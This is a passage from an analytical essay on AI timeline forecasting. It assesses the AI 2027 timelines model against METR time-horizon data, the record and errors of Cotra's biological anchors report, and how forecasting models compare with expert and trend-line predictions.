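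A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave a similar date, and the group took the agreement as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the same three people chose the inputs for all the methods. They acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views.

The November revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), concerns a harder milestone, an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Their main reason is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as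 before and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold, which puts the feedback from AI into AI research five months ahead of the AI 2027 story.

That is direct evidence about the process the model describes, which the 2025 version lacked, but it is uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how difficult the test questions were assumed to be. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80%.

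### Six curves in November 2026

In the critique, titotal also drew six curves that someone could defend with data from early 2025, but endorsed none of them. The curves' dates for the superhuman coder range from less than a year away to never. All six use the 80% horizon, while METR's latest headline figures use the 50% horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the 50% horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

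An AI's 80% horizon has to be shorter than its 50% horizon, so the best public models have 80% horizons below 27 hours, but how far below is uncertain. The 50% horizon was about four times the 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 14 times for Claude Opus 4.6. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at just over one hour. Applying those ratios to 27 hours gives an 80% horizon of roughly 2 to 7 hours.

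| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years | 80% horizon in November 2026 | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% quicker | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 | Over 10 years | Excluded |
| *AI 2027* superexponential, with research speed-up | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 | Over 1.5 months | Excluded |
| Exponential at the 2024–25 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 | About 16 hours | Probably too fast |
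| Gradual acceleration | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 | About 3 hours | Fits |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 | About 2 hours | Fits at 80%, too slow at 50% |
| S-curve that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never | Under 10 hours | Not excluded |

The first two curves fail without any conversion. They put the 80% horizon above 250 working hours by mid-2026, more than nine times the best 50% horizon METR has reported since. At the current doubling time, the stronger models that companies haven't released would have to be almost a year ahead just to reach 250 hours at 50%. The second curve uses Jurkovic's median inputs, so its failure doesn't refute the whole forecast, which spread its probability over many paths.

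The exponential at the 2024–25 pace doubles every 3.5 months, which almost exactly matches what METR now finds for the 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon appears to have grown more slowly. METR's long-run trend may have been about right for the 80% horizon, but it would have taken the 50% horizon from one hour in early 2025 to only about 8 hours by now. A forecaster who tested a curve drawn for one horizon against data for the other would therefore reject the wrong curve.

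The S-curve has a 10-hour ceiling, which titotal chose arbitrarily. The 50% horizon has already passed 10 hours and shows no sign of slowing, so the curve remains unrefuted mainly because nobody has tested it at 80%.

The data can't cleanly distinguish between the remaining curves. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which is wide because METR had few very long tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human completion times shifts the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size could bring the 2024–25 exponential back into range.

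Even a perfectly measured time horizon might not be enough to tell whether an AI is a superhuman coder, let alone an automated researcher. METR also tested AI on work that is harder to check, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

The story has held up better than the fastest curves. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the story's pace. By August the group had raised its estimate to 70–90%, depending on which measures it counted.

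### Who took notice

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks, by the team's count, and 166,000 watched an interview about it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Team members gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists, and a YouTube video about the story drew millions of views. On September 30, 2026, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that AI companies could automate their own research "any year now", with about a 50% chance by the end of 2028 (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026). Six weeks later, after METR's assessment, the forecast had moved to 2027.

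Press coverage often failed to distinguish a most likely year from a median. When the group lengthened its forecasts, some reports treated the change as a retreat from a firm prediction. In January 2026 the group published a correction, summarized in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, explaining that its members had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027.

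The effect on careers is harder to document. According to titotal, some people have based life decisions on AI 2027, and Lifland gives law school as an example of a choice that should depend on when AGI arrives, because its costs come early and its benefits late. These anecdotes don't show how many people changed their plans or whether the model persuaded them. The AI 2027 team says that the story went viral, not the timelines model. That is probably true, but titotal suspects that the story spread partly because it seemed to be backed by rigorous research. If so, the model influenced many people who never looked at its equations and had no way of knowing that its earliest dates came from a 10% figure with little support.

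## What does the record of the biological anchors model teach?

The fastest curves in the *AI 2027* model gave dates that proved too early, but the most influential forecast before it now looks too late. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated it in 2020 as a draft report on when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report is called biological anchors, or Bio Anchors, because it estimates the computation needed from comparisons with living things. Scott Alexander's summary, *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022), gives its forecast as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

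### Six comparisons with biology

The report measures computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Its main line of reasoning starts with the brain.

- The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses. If each fires once a second and each firing does the work of one FLOP, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second.
- Cotra assumed that AI would use computation about a tenth as efficiently, so a human-level system would need 10¹⁶ FLOP a second.
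- At 10 FLOP per connection, such a network would have 10¹⁵ adjustable connections, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020.
- Past training runs suggest that training this network would take about 10³⁰ FLOP if it can learn from feedback that arrives within minutes. The cost is about a thousand times higher if the feedback takes hours, and a million times higher if it takes years.

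Three other comparisons skip these steps. One multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP a second by the billion seconds of a human upbringing. Another adds up the computation in every animal brain since neurons evolved, treating all animals as nematodes (tiny worms) because other animals barely affect the total. The third is based on a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

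Cotra gave each comparison a probability of being the right one. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve each requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a limit. A commenter in the forum discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) quotes the report's median requirements and limits, which are somewhat higher than the round numbers above.

| Comparison | Probability | FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Most that algorithms could save |
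|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 100-fold |
| Brain-sized network, feedback in minutes | 20% | 10³¹ | 100-fold |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 1,000-fold |
| Brain-sized network, feedback in hours | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 1,000-fold |
| Brain-sized network, feedback in years | 15% | 10³⁸ | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 100,000-fold |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are too low, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains.

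Cotra derived a date by comparing these requirements with what a developer could afford. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and that the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of GDP.

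Suppose the requirement starts at 10³³ FLOP and also halves every 2.5 years. By 2040 it has halved eight times, to 3.9 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A dollar then buys 256 times as much compute as in 2020, and the largest budget is about $180 billion, enough for 4.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The largest budget therefore first covers the requirement in about 2040. The report has a later overall median because it puts 65% of the probability on comparisons that start above 10³³ FLOP and another 10% on none of the comparisons being enough.

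Cotra (2022) recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that the model's median of about 2050 was close to her overall view in 2020. By August 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

### A threefold error in the growth rate

Tom Davidson's successor model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, kept the idea of an effective-compute requirement and added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. John Crox checked its inputs against newer data from Epoch AI in *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025), and Alexander applied the results to both models in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026). By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Crox puts Davidson's forecast at about 2.5-fold and the actual growth at about 12-fold.

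The forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close. In the models, algorithms become 1.3 times as efficient each year, whereas Epoch's estimate was 3.0 times. On a logarithmic scale, this difference accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall in growth.

A simplified version of the model shows how much damage this can do. If the target is D orders of magnitude away and effective compute grows by a factor G each year, the wait is

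D / log₁₀ G years.

Alexander puts the distance at about 12 orders of magnitude, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and the brain-sized network with feedback in hours.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly gain from computing power | Total growth | Years to cross 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (assumed) | 2.8-fold (assumed) | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| 3.0-fold (measured) | 2.8-fold (assumed) | 8.3-fold | 13 |
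| 3.0-fold (measured) | 3.6-fold (measured) | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Starting from 2020, the first row gives 2042 and the last gives 2032. Cotra would have had to lower the target more than 300,000-fold to get the same ten-year change from that revision alone. A threefold error in yearly growth therefore mattered as much as an enormous error in one of the strange biological comparisons that readers naturally worried about.

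The report's spending assumption may be the next to prove wrong. Its budgets grow only 1.4-fold a year after 2025, while Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) finds that spending on computation is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. The companies' totals include more than the largest training run, so the comparison is rough.

### Where the low figure came from

Cotra's main source on algorithms was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They trained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the computation required halved about every 16 months.

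That is a 1.7-fold gain per year. Cotra lowered this to about 1.3-fold, reasoning that researchers can improve directly on a narrow, well-defined benchmark but not on a transformative AI that nobody has trained. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the error in algorithmic progress, and the rest was already in the study's figure. With 1.7-fold gains, the simplified model would still take 18 years to cross the 12 orders of magnitude.

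The study's rate was probably low because matching AlexNet had become easy. Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra, described the same effect in chess. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used, which makes two decades of progress look modest. But no practical amount of computation would bring the 1995 software to the 2015 standard. Measuring progress at an old level of performance leaves out most of what newer algorithms make possible.

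Better evidence was available. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* noted that Hernandez and Brown had also found faster gains for some language and game-playing systems. Cotra acknowledged the weakness in the report, writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

The corrected figure is also uncertain. Crox warns that algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure than computing power, and the lowest estimate that Tadepalli pooled for the growth model was only 1.09-fold a year. With that estimate and the measured growth in computing power, the simplified model takes 20 years, so someone who doubts the 3.0 figure could still defend a date around 2040.

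### Did one parameter spoil a sound model?

Alexander thinks Cotra was right that computing power would drive progress and would grow steadily enough to forecast. He also thinks that correcting only her estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought her forecast very close to today's. He says Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's growth figures.

Crox's own account attributes less of the shift to the growth figures, which alone move the date in Davidson's model from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. That change alone gives 2032, and the two together give late 2028. Crox's headline date of about 2030 is the average over a wider set of scenarios.

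The second change assumes that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a judgment Crox admits is hard to ground in data. It also replaces the biological target with one based on what AI can already do, so much of the corrected model's early date comes from dropping the biology.

Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress cause a further problem for Alexander's account. In the comparison with the highest probability, a brain-sized network with feedback in hours, the compute requirement halves every two years and can fall at most 1,000-fold, to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. If that limit is a hard stop, the requirement reaches it in 2040 at Cotra's rate and in 2026 at 3.0-fold a year. But under Cotra's other assumptions, a developer in 2040 can afford only 4.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, so training becomes affordable after 2040, on the same date at either rate. Correcting the rate would not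 have changed that date unless someone also raised the limit.

Later modelers kept the framework that Alexander praises but replaced the biological comparisons that gave the report its name. The AI Futures Project describes its model as a descendant of Cotra's and Davidson's, and the model still measures progress in effective compute. But as *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains, the original version used METR's time horizons to set the requirement for an automated coder.

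### Were the anchors evidence at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had rejected the whole method in 2021. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He argued that AI will use computation differently from a brain, just as it uses energy differently, so the brain's FLOP count is no guide to what AI will need. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar method in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010. In 2008, computers reached the speed Moravec had expected, but human-level AI did not follow.

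David Schneider-Joseph gives this objection a more precise form in a comment that Alexander reproduces in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra judged how the algorithms of 2020 compared with the brain by looking at how human technologies generally compare with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later. Yet by Cotra's own assumptions, algorithms improve about 50-fold to 1,000-fold in 20 years. An estimate that would hardly have changed over that time can't be a good measure of algorithms in a particular year.

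Averaging the six comparisons doesn't solve this. Averaging reduces error when the estimates are noisy measurements of the same quantity, but these are rival hypotheses whose medians differ by up to 13 orders of magnitude. Spreading probability across them is reasonable only if at least one is roughly right. Alexander replies that the extremes cancel out, and that using only the most plausible comparison barely changes the date. That shows that including the nematode-based estimate did little to distort the forecast, but the middle estimate may still be unsound because it also relies on the disputed comparison with the brain.

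Yudkowsky's positive prediction has held up less well. He expected that if AI came much later than 2025, it would come from methods that use computing power in ways Cotra hadn't imagined. Alexander, writing in February 2026, saw no such break, because most progress had come from scaling up deep learning. The best candidate for one is the arrival in 2024 of models that reason at length before answering. Developers can improve these models' performance by using more computation after training as well as during it, while the report's requirement covers only training. But the models are built on the networks that scaling produced, so they look more like an extension of the old approach than the replacement Yudkowsky described.

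He argued that the report's dates were more likely to be too late than too early, and he was right about the direction of the error. His reason was that researchers would look for a faster route if the known one was slow. The known route turned out to be fast enough that this reasoning remains largely untested.

Kokotajlo's experience is evidence that the model was useful even with bad inputs. He recalls replacing the values in Cotra's spreadsheet with ones he believed and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky answers that if the same model can yield either 2030 or 2050, people must be starting from an intuition and looking for inputs that match it. Kokotajlo accepts that this often happens but says working with the model changed his intuitions. Both may be right, because the spreadsheet helped him find out what his beliefs implied, but the early date came from those beliefs rather than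 from biology.

### The critics who looked at the inputs

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model, though elaborate, depended mostly on the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. Chip prices fell roughly as expected, so he had singled out the wrong input. But he also objected that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. Of the critics Alexander reviews, he came closest to identifying the actual error in advance.

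Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, objected that the model should have used distributions instead of single values for the rates at which chips and algorithms improve. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data than Cotra, also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. Distributions would have shown how strongly the date depended on these rates, but they might not have included the true values. Cotra's sources gave halving times of 13 to 36 months, or gains of 1.3-fold to 1.9-fold a year. Even with the fastest of these rates, the simplified model gives a wait of 17 years instead of 12. A distribution helps only if the modeler allows for all the available studies measuring the wrong thing.

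Varying the inputs by hand didn't expose the problem either. In 2022 Alexander tried the study's faster rate for algorithms, but at the same time he slowed the fall in chip prices, lowered economic growth, cut the spending limit to a tenth and changed the probabilities of the comparisons. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, so he concluded that the changes didn't do much. Changing one input at a time would have been more informative, although the limits on algorithmic progress might still have hidden the effect.

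### What Open Philanthropy did with it

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was probably the largest funder of AI safety work, and Alexander wrote in 2022 that the report was likely to affect millions of dollars in grants. In December 2025 Yudkowsky went further, saying that the foundation's long timelines and low estimates of the danger had effectively controlled its funding. He recalled staff telling him that MIRI should expect decisions based on roughly those views. He also suspects that the foundation found the report's median comfortable. He invited insiders to contradict him.

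The foundation's statements suggest a looser connection. When Cotra posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she said its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation, had written in 2016 that he gave AI high priority partly because he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Cotra's model gave about a 15% chance by 2036, so it met that condition despite its late median.

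Several people with knowledge of the foundation replied to Yudkowsky. One who oversaw its work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, evidently Karnofsky, remembers spending significant time on what to do if only ten, five or three years remained. Another believes that most of the AI safety money went to projects aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years. A third agrees that the organization's median timeline was about 30 years in 2020 but thinks it made little difference to grants for technical research, because people usually prefer to act on short timelines, where they can have more influence.

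These are recollections from after AI had advanced much faster than most people expected, and nobody in the discussion supported them with grant records or gave a clear example of a grant that the foundation delayed, reduced or refused because of the report. Karnofsky recalls that people with the shortest timelines wanted faster spending, with more for alignment research and less for policy. He thinks following their advice would often have led to worse decisions, and he doesn't wish the foundation had been keener to spend, even assuming AGI is now only a year away. The foundation spent more slowly than some people urged, but whether Cotra's dates contributed to that is unknown.

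The report may have had more influence through people who deferred to the foundation's judgment, and through Cotra herself, who, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, later led its grantmaking for technical AI safety. But in Cotra's 2021 *AMA*, an admiring reader suggested that moving everyone's median from 2050 to 2032 would change few decisions about what to work on, because people choose mainly by how tractable and neglected a problem is and how well it suits them. That is plausible for someone choosing a research topic, but less so for a foundation deciding how quickly to spend its money.

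## How have models done against experts and trend lines?

Later forecasters corrected the biological anchors model using newer trend data and their own judgments. A skeptic would drop the model and rely on the trends and judgments directly.

There is a strong case for letting experts overrule a model, because they know things that nobody has written into an equation. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that reliably predicts whether a certain professor will go to the movies on a given night. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Staff at an AI company may likewise know about a failed training run or a promising new method, which a model with five variables would leave out.

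Extrapolating a trend requires no theory, so a mistaken theory can't make the forecast wrong. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) describes a preprint in which University of Pennsylvania researchers argued that the apparently exponential growth of AI time horizons was an S-curve about to level off. On the day the preprint came out, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the exponential trend.

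*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), rates trends in computing power as a highly robust signal and specific predicted dates as a weak one. Language models drafted most of the text, and researchers checked it. The report adds that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested Cotra's model or Davidson's. But its ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are. Measuring the signals' accuracy would require scoring forecasts against events.

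### Forecasts with known outcomes

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions about world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Four concerned AI milestones that both groups had thought unlikely.

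| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, but the superforecasters were more cautious and came closer. For example, machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million, and the experts' was 0.60 million.

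Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend formula. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes these results partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The comparison pools all 38 questions, so it doesn't show how well the trend formula did on AI.

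A group that already expected fast progress forecast AI benchmarks much better. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted, around the start of 2025, where AI would stand at the end of the year. The AI Digest ran the survey and recruited most respondents through X and its newsletter. Nearly three quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

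| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Some people answered after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to about 72%, which made those two forecasts easier. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%, but a later correction widened the miss from 6 points to 13. The largest miss was 20 points, on Cybench. Respondents who explained their low forecasts tended to say that the benchmark looked hard or that companies would be reluctant to report high scores, and didn't extend the existing trend. In this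 case, using judgment to override the trend made the forecast worse.

Their record outside the benchmarks was mixed. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the total was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the biological, chemical and nuclear risks from its models to "high", and OpenAI did so. They also thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

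In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, what the leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

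Forecasters have sometimes underestimated AI progress by a wide margin. In August 2025, as part of a Forecasting Research Institute panel, Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025, as the AI Digest's respondents had expected, and it reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

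Todd chose which forecasts to compare, including some of Todd's own, so the comparison is less rigorous than the tournament. More importantly, all the AI questions depend on how fast AI progressed during one short period. When progress is fast, anyone who habitually expects fast progress looks skilled. Company leaders have commercial reasons to be optimistic whatever the facts, so their good record over these 18 months is weak evidence that they would notice a slowdown.

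### Has anyone compared all three?

Nobody appears to have published a study that scores toy models, experts and trend lines on the same questions. The tournament compared people with trend formulas but included no model of how AI progress works. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own *AI 2027* story but not its timelines model, and the grade depends on how they averaged. Using their preferred method, which groups the predictions by category, they estimated progress at 58–66% of the story's pace. Treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

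One question allows a rough comparison: how long will the 80% time horizon be at the end of 2026? The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts its panel made in April and May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The two trend lines in the table start from that record on April 20 and use METR's doubling times for the 50% horizon, which are 196 days over the long run and 131 days since 2023.

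| Source | 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| General public | 3 hours |
| Experts | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Long-run trend | 3.7 hours |
| Trend since 2023 | 5.8 hours |
| Todd | 6 hours |
| *AI 2027* superexponential curve, with research speed-up | Over 250 working hours |

On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That result accounted for nearly all the growth the experts had expected for the whole year. It also counts against METR's long-run exponential, which, extended from early 2025, would have reached only about 2 hours by November. The *AI 2027* curve was too high by a much larger margin, but it came out a year before the panel answered.

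Models look better when judged by their predicted arrival dates. Cotra's model gave a median of about 2050 in 2020. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median on the forecasting site Metaculus was then about 2070, and surveys of AI researchers gave 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The panel's experts still gave 2050 in the spring of 2026, assuming that AGI arrives this century. So despite a threefold error in one of its main inputs, Cotra's model gave a date two decades earlier than Metaculus did in 2020, and about the same date as the expert panel did six years later. If advanced AI arrives in the next few years, all of these dates will have been too late, but the model's will have been closer than most.

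Nobody can check these dates yet, and they refer to different milestones. When the question changed from machines that outperform people at every task to the full automation of labor, the researchers' median moved from 2047 to 2116. The two questions sound alike, so a 69-year gap between the answers makes it hard to tell how much the experts know about this subject. Anyone who discounts toy models because of the biological anchors error should discount the surveys at least as much.

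### Formulas against judgment in other fields

Psychologists have compared formulas with experts for decades, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of questions such as which patients would recover and which prisoners would reoffend. In all but one, simple statistical rules did about as well as the professionals or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies, found the same pattern. The formulas were clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the experts were in 8, and the two were close in the rest. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

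Even very crude formulas can predict better than human judges. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes studied models that add up the relevant factors without finding the best weight for each. In one example, human judges' predictions of graduate students' grades at the University of Illinois had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. A formula that weighted every factor equally reached 0.60, and a statistically fitted formula tested on new cases reached 0.57. A formula fitted to the judges' own predictions reached 0.50. It used only what the judges knew but applied it consistently, while the judges varied from one case to the next.

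These studies are the best evidence against trusting experts over simple models in general, but they may not carry over to a single unprecedented transition. The researchers all had many similar cases with known outcomes, so they could learn which factors mattered and in which direction, and discard a formula that failed. A modeler of AI races or intelligence explosions has no earlier cases to learn from, so they have to choose the variables by argument.

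The formulas are also less sensitive to errors than growth models are. Dawes's factors were mostly correlated, so a student with good test scores tended to have good earlier grades, and changing the weights barely changed the ranking. In a growth model, a modest change in λ − β can move the forecast from a slowdown to infinity. Dawes's finding that simple addition is robust is therefore little evidence about equations whose output feeds back into them.

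The lack of earlier cases hurts experts too. People become good at judgment when they make many similar predictions and soon learn the results, and AI researchers have had no such practice at predicting AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of AI arrival dates, which found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts' predictions. They also point out that no evidence shows whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject matters more here than superforecasters' skill at forecasting. In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so it couldn't help anyone choose between those views.

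Experts can even misjudge their own experience. In a randomized trial by METR, described in the RAND report, experienced software developers took 19% longer when they used early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Models that start from how much AI speeds up coding use beliefs like these as inputs, and asking experts for their overall view instead doesn't avoid such misjudgments.

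Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers still need to learn how much of this skill applies to other kinds of question, including conditional ones about how one event would change the chance of another. Most policy uses of toy models involve conditional questions. Gan's race model, for example, compares what happens with and without a common rule on speed, and neither an expert's predicted date nor a trend line provides that comparison.

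### Which stretch of the trend?

A forecaster has to choose where a trend line starts, and Todd gives this choice as a major reason for forecasts that were too slow. In early 2025, AI progress had been faster since 2024 than before, and it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old and new rates, and the faster one continued. The same choice accounts for the difference between 3.7 and 5.8 hours in the time-horizon table. Making this choice takes at least a rough theory as well as data, because it depends on whether whatever caused the change is still operating.

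Forecasters who extend a trend also have to choose its shape. Many of the AI Digest's respondents expected company revenue to keep growing two- or threefold a year. Threefold growth from the correct starting point of $6.4 billion, which few of them had, gives $19.2 billion, but revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. On benchmarks, Todd hadn't fully appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who extends the same scores in percentage points will expect much slower progress.

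Early data from an S-curve also look almost exactly like an exponential. In the standard (logistic) S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the rate is only 10% lower than at the start, and measurement error could easily hide the difference. Yet an exponential extended from that point passes the ceiling after another 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months with a doubling time of 131 days. The Pennsylvania preprint was wrong about when the curve would bend, but the models released that day don't rule out a later bend.

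Trend lines are least useful for predicting what happens once AI does the research, which is the most important question in this field. All the data come from a period when humans did most of it. A forecaster who extends an exponential through full automation assumes that the boost from better AI researchers exactly cancels the growing difficulty of finding ideas (λ = β in the growth equation). The forecaster is then also using a toy model, and has fixed its most uncertain parameter at an exact value.

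Even a correct trend can't tell forecasters when an automated researcher will arrive unless they decide what time horizon or benchmark score would amount to one, and the *AI 2027* forecasters' thresholds differed by a factor of 80. Trends are most reliable over a year or two, for quantities that researchers already measure. In those cases, they deserve more weight than a toy model that contradicts them. Forecasters need a model to predict later events, even if they don't write it down.

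### Is a model separate evidence?

A model can't correct its author's judgment if that judgment determined the result. When Alexander concluded that one badly estimated parameter had spoiled the biological anchors forecast, a reader suggested instead that social pressure may have more or less fixed the answer in advance. In the reader's view, if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have adjusted some other input until the date looked reasonable again. The reader was alleging the motivated reasoning that most people engage in, not deliberate deception. As evidence, the reader noted that Cotra later moved her dates in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she said this was mostly the result of thinking and talking with people, and less because of events.

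Alexander replied that looking into the case had made him believe this less. He said the study Cotra used was the only one on algorithmic progress at the time, so she had little room to choose another figure. He added that even rounding it up would have left the forecast far too late. The reader answered that Cotra's 2022 update listed about five changes that brought the date forward, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. A reasonable version of the model could therefore have given an earlier date in 2020.

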